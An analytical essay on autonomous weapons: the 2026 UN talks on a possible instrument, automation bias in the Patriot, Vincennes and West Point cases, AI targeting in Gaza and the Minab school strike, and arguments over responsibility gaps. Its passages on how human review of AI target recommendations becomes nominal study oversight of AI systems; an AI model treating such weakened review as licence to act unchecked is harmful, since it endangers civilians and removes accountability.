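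The same paper proposes wording for the ban on weapons that target people. The ban would cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC cites the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also argues that if armies develop such weapons, police forces may acquire them too, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. The experts did not adopt the ban.

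The text was cut further in the final session, from 31 August to 4 September. On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to that day's UN transcript, he said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it as necessary for agreement.

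Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other deletions from the draft and attributes them to states including Russia and the United States. The final report no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It covers only international humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered international law in general. The listed deletions do not include the limits on target types, area and time.

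Russia had complained that nobody had made clear what those four terms meant or how states would apply them, and had offered to help define them. According to the UN transcript, Pakistan's delegate responded by explaining why the text needed each one. Under the text, people are to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that its use will be lawful. They can do that only if its behaviour is predictable, and their forecast is useful only if the weapon reliably behaves that way. After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to find out what happened and hold someone to account.

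Pakistan had the stronger argument, at least on the first two terms. With a limit on time and area, the brigade commander knows where and when the drones may strike, but not what they will mistake for a gun. The deletion did not remove the idea completely, since the chair told the preparatory meeting that the final text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. But "can understand" is a vaguer test than reliability, which engineers can at least try to measure.

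The Americans also contested smaller points of wording. One clause forbade making civilians "the object of an attack by LAWS". Their delegate objected that such weapons are not persons and so have no object of attack, and suggested "by means of LAWS" instead. The change makes clear that a human carries out the attack and the weapon is only the means.

On the last day, according to a UN transcript, In den Bosch also explained how to read the final definition. He said it applies to what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. A weapon falls under the definition if the people planning or carrying out an attack name only a class of targets, within which the system determines what to attack. If they have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, they have not left the choice to the system.

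The distinction only partly resolves Just Security's example of the drone swarm and the scattered tanks. The swarm can find the tanks again only by looking for vehicles of the right kind, which is closer to searching for a class of target. Under the chair's reading, it is unclear whether the original choice still covers that search.

Türkiye reads the paragraph on human control as allowing a weapon to perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. This reading fits the December draft, which restricts changes to the mission far more than the weapon's actions within it, although one would expect a permissive reading from Türkiye because it opposes a binding treaty.

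### National policy and voluntary declarations

Like the Geneva text, the Pentagon's directive tells forces to set limits of time and area, but it backs them with a procedure. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons, and developers must test them under realistic conditions. The directive is more fragile, though, because it binds only the American military and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking other countries. The White House's 90-day deadline for an update ran out in September 2026. The directive also affects private contracts. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, when the AI company Anthropic sought limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in its dealings with the Pentagon, officials resisted and insisted on "any lawful use". OpenAI then reached an agreement that refers to existing policy requirements for human control. A contract that relies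 on policy in this way may lose its protection if the policy changes.

In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support software, which the Geneva text leaves out. Endorsing states agree to keep these systems within a responsible human chain of command, to train users against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but these commitments are not legally binding. A separate series of summits on military AI has also produced voluntary principles. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but the United States and China did not.

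In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate, non-binding resolution on nuclear weapons. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The United States, Britain and France had earlier said that they would keep humans in control of nuclear launches, so they probably objected more to the resolution than to the principle.

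### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. By early September, 76 states had backed negotiations on a binding instrument, including a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128). In October, 163 states approved a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then formally proposed treaty negotiations, Khaama Press reports, citing Reuters.

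The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Lex International, a Geneva foundation that funds work on the issue, also counts India among the main opponents, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune. The United States worries about losing flexibility, while Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could make it easier to respect the law of armed conflict.

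Other military powers took positions in between. China said it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Britain praised the experts' report and asked for a next step that could "command broad support", without saying whether that should be a treaty. Ukraine, where companies build autonomous drones and Russian drones attack cities, was among the states that supported a new protocol or could accept one. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian, adds that Russia dragged out the proceedings.

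The delegates agreed in the early hours of 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president said they settled on "develop" because some had objected to "negotiate" in the mandate. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument by consensus. It must also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and a binding protocol remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of the year. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

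The change is larger than the campaigners' disappointment suggests. Under the previous mandate the experts only had to formulate elements, while under this one they are to produce an instrument. But decisions still require consensus, so the states that cut the text in September can cut it again. Austria had warned that another round of deliberation would not resolve what the last one left open. Treaty supporters could also go through the General Assembly, which decides by vote. It passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 to 3 in December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A treaty made in the General Assembly could set precise limits on targets, time and area without Russia's consent, but it would bind Russia and the United States only if they joined.

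## What human approval of an AI recommendation achieves

A rule that keeps a human in the loop protects people only if the human's decision to accept or reject a system's proposals affects which attacks go ahead. An approval looks the same in a log whether the reviewer accepted the proposal after weighing the evidence or because forty more were waiting.

Military leaders often treat approval as proof that a human decided. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast quantities of information during the 2026 campaign against Iran, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Even if humans had the final authority over every strike, it would still be unclear how much they knew when they approved one.

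### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on the machine's wrong advice (errors of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission). People with the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, reject automated advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable.

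In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American battery of Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The case is often discussed as a possible example of automation bias. According to the board of inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it heading straight for the battery. The soldiers, who had about a minute to decide, sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

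According to the board, Patriot crews trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The board also criticised other people's earlier choices. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq might have. The battery had also gone into action without its full communications equipment, so its crew had a poorer picture of the air traffic around them. These are British investigators' findings about an American crew, and they can't establish what the soldiers were thinking. Given what was on the display, firing may even have been reasonable.

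People can also make the opposite error and reject a computer's correct output. The best-known example is from 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. A navy that trained its crews only to distrust their computers would therefore risk more errors of this kind.

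### The West Point experiment

Kahn and her colleagues also tested how future officers respond to advice from AI. In May 2025 they ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. To make the groups similar, they used only people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

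Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and said whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds for each. In each round they gave an answer, received advice, and then confirmed or changed their answer.

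The researchers varied the advice at random. It came from an AI or a human analyst, who either had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in the middle of it, and it was either right or wrong. These variations make eight conditions, and in a ninth the participants received no advice. To measure automation bias, the researchers looked only at the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture:

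| Measure (easier rounds with AI advice) | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change to the AI's right answer, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public on either measure. The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. Their 95% intervals run from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had completed its testing as when it had not, while the adviser's testing status made almost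 no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it is much more common than automation bias. But 44.4% of all rounds is implausibly high as a measure of aversion. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and the cadet had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their own answers.

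The reason the cadets did better is also uncertain. They had more AI training than the public, but they were also better at the task. They got 77% correct in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of this difference in skill. The cadets were also volunteers from one course who had not yet served as officers, and nobody would die if they answered incorrectly.

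Participants in the experiment also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, while military staff who review a computer-generated target list see the proposal first and may never form a separate view. The picture contained enough information to expose wrong advice, which a file on a target may not. The experiment could not test errors of omission.

Better software will not necessarily solve the problem, because people who use a system that is nearly always right get little practice in spotting its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were constantly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied.

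### Target recommendations in Gaza

Israel's army has used a system called Gospel to recommend sites to bomb in Gaza, and one called Lavender to help find suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender proposed before authorising an attack, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

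The army denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted in the rules of engagement. But they discuss this only in a footnote that relies on an article in The Washington Post.

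Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that people in both Israel and the United States have formal authority to veto every target that AI generates, but that the number of targets, the speed of the process and the opacity of the software make real control unlikely. They quote Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, who says that only around 90% of the targets identified were legitimate. That figure also appears to come from the unnamed officers, and outsiders can't check it.

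The two sides contradict each other on what Lavender does, but their accounts of how people reviewed its output are partly compatible. An army can require analysts to examine every target independently while some of them, under pressure, skip that step. To determine how often that happened, investigators would need the review logs and the evidence analysts opened before approving each strike.

### The school in Minab

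On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. People choose a Tomahawk's target, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike.

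The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images suggest that it had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. Its absence from pictures of that age is hard to explain, given what the 2018 image shows.

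Staff then entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The school was among the targets recommended for the first day.

Sources disagree about how much the AI contributed to that choice. Maven incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude, and Küsters and Conradie call it "increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school as a target. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and other sources who blame the people who compile target lists years before a possible war. Their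 account fits the evidence better, since the wrong classification was in the database long before Maven processed it.

Reports also differ on how many of the day's targets came from software. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Military Times also says Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. That error rate would matter a great deal for moving targets such as vehicles, but the school was a fixed site already on file.

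The clearest sign of automation bias at Minab comes from officials who told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though why they expected this is unclear. Maven gave no warning, and if staff took that as reassurance, they made an error of omission, a kind of error that the West Point experiment could not test. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

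Most of this comes from anonymous officials. In October 2026, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the inquiry's report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### Minutes per target and errors that pass

Central Command said it struck over 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers working in parallel would have had longer for each target. If 20 teams worked around the clock, each would handle about 50 targets and could spend about 29 minutes on each.

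The figure of 20 teams is an assumption, and the real average could be quite different. Former officers told Albergotti that the Minab site would have been reviewed in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, so some of the work happened before the first day. Armies may also use AI to get by with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken a targeting cell with over 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. If 20 people formed five teams of four and had to review 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 7 minutes.

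The number of errors that get through depends on how many the software makes and how many the reviewers catch. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, which is the error rate implied by Dorsey's figure for Gaza. Suppose also that the reviewers never reject a correct target:

| Errors that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Wrong share of approved targets |
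|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 30% | 70 | 970 | 7.2% |
| 80% | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |

Good review prevents 80 wrongful attacks in this example, but a higher volume can cancel the gain. If the software proposes 5,000 targets with the same error rate, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors still approve 100 wrong targets, as many as if nobody had reviewed the original 1,000. They would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, because they would have less time for each target.

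A second reviewer helps only if the two tend to miss different things. If each independently catches 80% of errors, 4 out of 100 errors get past both. If both consult the same outdated database, the second may catch nothing the first missed, and 20 get through. At Minab the target passed through several stages of assessment, but extra stages could add little if they all relied on the same record.

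### What a reviewer needs

An approval counts as a decision only if the reviewer has enough time, independent information and the freedom to refuse.

Time is the easiest of these to measure. The Patriot crew had about a minute and believed that a missile was coming at them, so they could hardly have investigated further. The staff preparing the attack on Iran were not under fire. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, they had less time to finalise targets because the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault. With Maven, staff did in several minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in past conflicts. They could have used the time saved to check the lists, unless their commanders used it to add targets.

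Independent information is evidence from outside the system that makes the recommendation. Extra time spent rereading the same database entry would not have saved the school. Albergotti points out that reviewers had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. An internet search could have found the school, which had its own website.

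The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams used to provide this kind of outside check. They mapped where civilians were, assessed who might be present at a target and proposed less risky ways to attack it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one, the Los Angeles Times reports. None of the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had chosen not to involve them in planning. The officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

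Freedom to refuse means that a reviewer can say no, or ask for more time, without being punished or routinely overruled. A reviewer whose refusals never change anything does not control the attack, however good their information is. *Governing Acceleration*, an essay by an Oxford student in the Oxford Political Review, argues that when a system presents its recommendations with high confidence, disagreement can look reckless and delay incompetent. Albergotti reports a similar worry that reviewers will give in to pressure to approve targets before checking for danger to civilians.

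There is less evidence on this condition than on the other two. The reporting on Minab describes haste and bad data, but not a reviewer who tried to stop the strike and failed. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject would provide some evidence. A rejection rate close to zero would be suspicious if independent checks showed that the software often made mistakes.

### Stronger approval or better preparation

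Supporters of the decision view can accept all of this and ask for stronger human control. If reviewers approve targets too quickly, armies can give them more time and staff. The Oxford essay proposes mandatory human review at key points of escalation, built-in delays for especially risky decisions, and independent teams that challenge the software's recommendations before anyone acts on them. Küsters and Conradie also want meaningful human control, but think Western countries can defend it strategically only if other countries accept verifiable limits. Otherwise, they argue, the countries that restrain themselves would be at a disadvantage without making war more humane overall.

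These proposals would slow an army down, which could be fatal to a Patriot crew facing a real missile. The case for slowing down is strongest for deliberate attacks on fixed sites, such as a naval headquarters, because staff know the target well in advance and waiting a day usually does little harm. The school in Minab was listed as this kind of target.

Critics of the decision view focus on what people had decided before the reviewer saw the target. An official cited by KEYT said the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. In 2025 it also ended a three-year-old programme that called for deeper planning to protect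 civilians. Current and former officials told her that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. According to an article in Lawfare, the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only an institutional commitment to doing so.

The Patriot case also supports the critics, because the criteria were too broad and the communications equipment was missing before the Tornado appeared. Gaza does too, if Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders had decided beforehand how certain an identification needed to be. The same researchers warn that, under standing procedures, soldiers may have to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual soldiers to resist automation bias would not help much in that case, because those who followed the AI's bad advice would be obeying their superiors.

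The critics have the better explanation of what went wrong at Minab. Even a conscientious reviewer would have struggled to overcome an outdated classification, a rushed schedule and the absence of specialists in civilian harm, all of which resulted from other people's choices. But however carefully an army prepares its target list, someone has to check it again shortly before an attack, because sites can change after they are classified. The classification at Minab was presumably correct when someone first entered it, and the site later changed.

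Software can do part of that work. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. Proposals to move control to the design stage would go further in this direction. Such a function could also make the original problem worse if staff assume that somebody has checked every unflagged target.

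## Whether a weapon decides, and who answers for it

People who argue about whether an autonomous weapon "decides" to attack often use the word in different senses. In a functional sense, a weapon decides if its processing determines which object it hits, just as a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating. In a fuller sense, deciding means weighing the reasons for and against an act and being answerable for the result, as when a soldier shoots a man and may have to explain the shot to a court.

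Autonomous weapons decide in the functional sense. When the brigade's drones search for artillery, their software selects which gun they attack. Few people think that today's weapons decide in the fuller sense. The decision view may therefore seem confused, since machines can't take over a kind of decision they can't make. Its supporters can reply that they object because a person used to weigh whether to kill this particular enemy, and now nobody does. That reply is weaker if somebody did the weighing before the weapon started its search.

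### The argument that people have already decided

The legal scholar Tim McFarland argues that running a weapon's software is a way for people to control the weapon, whether or not anyone can watch or intervene. His post *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) appeared on the ICRC's blog but does not represent the organisation's position. He reasons that people write the software, which, malfunctions aside, determines when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it. Even if the software learns, people wrote the procedure by which it learns.

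On this account, an army that picks an autonomous weapon over a manual one replaces a decision someone makes during the attack with a decision process that people defined earlier and a machine carries out. The decision remains human, but McFarland accepts that its character may change. Operators may still select individual targets, or they may make only broader, "policy-like" decisions and rely on the software to apply them.

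The law of armed conflict supports him insofar as it places its duties on people. Critics often say that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians and so violate the principle of distinction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, replies that they misunderstand the principle, which binds combatants. Using a weapon that can't tell the difference may well violate the principle, but the violation would be the combatant's.

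A later summary of McFarland's work, *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, says that those responsible for a weapon must keep the practical ability to meet their legal duties after launch. They need enough information about the attack and enough power to change what the weapon does. He treats this as risk management, in which someone watches for developments that would make a violation unacceptably likely. The risks include software meeting situations its developers never prepared it for, and "runaway failure" when nobody can step in.

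Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, writes in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* that McFarland's position departs from the prevailing opinion among scholars and diplomats. Winter wants a human to supervise a weapon throughout its operation and be able to intervene, partly because AI systems reproduce the biases in their training data. But the two disagree mainly about how much supervision weapons need, so someone could accept McFarland's account of who decides and still want all the supervision Winter asks for.

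A reader commenting on McFarland's post raised a more serious objection, doubting that a programmer's decision about how to build the software corresponds to the weapon's assessment that a particular object is a military objective. The legal question is whether a particular vehicle is a military objective at the time and place of the attack, and neither the programmer nor the commander who launched the weapon has seen that vehicle. They decided on a policy, such as attacking anything in the area that the software classifies as a self-propelled gun. They can be responsible for a policy, as lawmakers are, but how well they decided depends on how much they knew about what it would lead the weapon to hit.

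### Five weapons and what their users knew

That knowledge varies a great deal between weapons:

| Weapon | What sets off the attack | What the person who activated it knew about what it would hit |
|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel landmine | Pressure on a fuse | Anyone who steps there, until someone clears the mine or it stops working |
| Homing missile | The heat, radar reflection or image of the target it has locked on to | A particular ship, aircraft or vehicle |
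| Loitering munition that seeks radars | A radio signal that matches a stored description | Some radar of a known type in the area, if one is switched on |
| Drone with trained image recognition | A camera image that resembles patterns the software has learned | Something the software takes for, say, an artillery gun, with an error rate known from tests |
| System that keeps learning after deployment | Whatever the current state of the software responds to | How an earlier state of the software behaved in tests |

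The landmine is the simplest device of the five, yet the person who lays it knows very little about whom it will kill. Nobody says that a mine decides in the fuller sense, and the soldier who laid it did make a decision. McFarland cites mines, along with missiles that nobody can steer in flight, as evidence that armies already tolerate weapons beyond direct human intervention. By contrast, Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and co-author of the minotaur paper, argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that antipersonnel mines are immoral partly because no one takes responsibility for who dies. Most states have banned antipersonnel mines by treaty. A weapon can therefore be unacceptable even though a human made every decision about it.

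The homing missile fits McFarland's argument best, because the operator selects the target and the missile only steers toward it. A decoy may still divert the missile, but the operator knows what it was meant to hit. Sparrow agrees that such weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

The operator of a radar-seeking munition such as the Harpy does not know which object it will strike, or whether it will find one, but does know the criterion for selecting a target. People wrote the description of the radar signal, and an engineer can read it, check it against the radars that civilian airports use, and correct it. The description includes nothing about people standing next to the radar.

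Nobody writes the equivalent description for a drone with trained image recognition. Andreas Matthias explained why in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and its trainers can't read these as rules. They can only feed it test images and observe the output. They may even teach it a distinction that they couldn't put into words themselves. So when the commander orders attacks on self-propelled guns, the software applies the category it learned, which may differ from the commander's in ways that only testing can reveal.

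The commander can then know the odds of an error, but not which attack will go wrong or what it will hit instead. Suppose the software picks the right kind of object 95% of the time in tests and the drones make ten attacks. If conditions match the tests and the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance of at least one wrong target. In the strike on Zaporizhzhia, operators reportedly chose a filling station and left the final selection to software of this type.

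Even the 95% figure is unreliable if the system keeps learning. When another reader raised this with McFarland, he replied that developers would have to keep whatever a weapon could learn within legal and ethical limits. He left open whether they must foresee every change or only guarantee those limits, and whether lawyers should review each new behaviour or the learning process itself. The timing of the learning matters because developers can test every version before it flies if they retrain the software between missions, but not if it learns during a mission.

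McFarland's claim that people made the decision holds for all five cases, because someone chose to use the weapon each time. His stronger claim, that the weapon carries out a decision process that people defined, is accurate for the missile and the radar-seeker. It is less accurate for the image-recognition drone, because people chose the examples and the training method but did not define the resulting category. Matthias describes this as a transfer of control from the programmer to the machine's environment. The transfer goes furthest when the machine learns while in use.

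The stronger claim, that the weapon carries out its user's decision, fails once the person launching it can no longer predict, even statistically, what kinds of things it will attack. That could happen with a learning system whose developers set no tested limits, but also with a fixed model used in terrain unlike its training data. The claim is then true only in the limited sense that the user chose to launch the weapon without knowing what it would attack.

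### The responsibility gap

Matthias's paper gave the responsibility gap its name. His worked examples are mostly civilian, and his argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do.
3. They therefore lack enough control, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible.
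4. Society will not give up such machines, so there will be a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly answer.

According to Matthias, the operating manual settles who is responsible for an ordinary machine. It describes what the device will do, and anyone who then uses the device accepts responsibility for the consequences. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Neither rule works for a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting, because the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory and has to make some errors in order to learn.

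The second step is ambiguous. Nobody can predict each action of a learning machine, but its makers may be able to predict how often it goes wrong and in what ways. Matthias considers this point in a footnote but rejects it, arguing that a statistic such as 97% of lifts running close to their optimum does not rule out errors and so does not help settle who is responsible.

That standard is too strict for war. An artillery officer knows only statistically where shells will land, and armies still hold the officer responsible for the ones that miss. Sparrow accepts this because the officer accepted the risk when giving the order to fire. However, stray shells usually land around the point the gunners aimed at, so the officer knows whom they endanger, whereas a misclassification can send a drone towards a harvester anywhere in the search area.

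Sparrow's own argument starts from the moral requirement that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, but objects to a type of weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame.

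He then imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so deliberately, perhaps to frighten others or to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners, and he rules out any malfunction. He considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. And the more a system learns and chooses for itself, the less they could have predicted or controlled. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
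- **The commanding officer.** If the weapon is merely unreliable, the officer answers for it as for artillery. But if it really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and punishing the officer would be unfair.
- **The machine.** Holding it responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer. A machine that suffered in a morally serious way would be a person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

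Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He doubts that requiring human approval would solve the problem for long, since faster combat and jammed radio links will push armies to drop the requirement. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on an AI system that labels aircraft as friend or foe, and it is then unclear who is responsible for a wrong label.

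Sparrow's argument requires weapons that are independent enough to relieve the officer of blame but are not responsible themselves. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, contends that this argument rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. A critic could ask how a machine's decision can relieve the officer of responsibility if the machine decides only functionally, and so isn't responsible itself. Sparrow answers with the example of child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, though it would be wrong to punish them as adults.

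The comparison with child soldiers shows that such a middle position is possible, but it also suggests a way to hold someone responsible. International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them in fighting, so an adult who sends such a child into battle can go to prison for it, whatever the child then does. States could likewise make it a crime to launch an uncontrollable weapon. Sparrow says that the weapons that existed when he wrote were still comparable to long-range weapons that may go astray, and he does not claim that any had reached the middle position. None of the five weapons above has reasons for what it does, so his argument applies to them less directly than Matthias's, which requires only unpredictability.

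### Commanders and the duty to foresee

Most replies to the responsibility gap begin with the commander. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, write that command responsibility persists however autonomous the system is. This is right about who has the duties, but convicting a commander is harder. The criminal doctrine of command responsibility lets courts punish superiors who knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not prevent the crimes or punish the subordinates. A drone can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would usually have to show that the commander's own decision to launch was criminal.

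Criminal liability requires proof of a state of mind. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) argues that autonomous weapons may sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody could or should then be criminally liable under existing international law. The International Criminal Court applies a stricter test. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), Article 30 of the court's statute requires both intent and knowledge. It adds that the judges in the *Katanga* case declined to extend liability to people who foresee a harmful outcome and accept the risk.

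Suppose the brigade's drones destroy a combine harvester and kill the farmer. If the commander relied on sound tests on similar terrain, there is no crime. If the commander knew that the software often misidentifies harvesters as guns and launched the drones anyway, the launch may have been reckless, and recklessness can be enough for some war crimes under the standard Crootof describes. On Justice in Conflict's reading, the International Criminal Court would probably still acquit.

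Militaries can penalize officers without proving a crime. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of the US Navy, which can remove a captain whose ship has a negligent collision while she is asleep in her cabin, on the grounds that she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Losing a command is a lighter and fairer penalty than prison for someone who intended no harm. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about the officer, though the farmer's family may find the penalty too light.

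Some philosophers propose that a sufficiently senior officer or minister could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. That person could hardly complain later that it was unfair to hold them responsible. Criminal courts, however, judge what people did and intended, so such a promise could support a resignation or compensation, but not a conviction.

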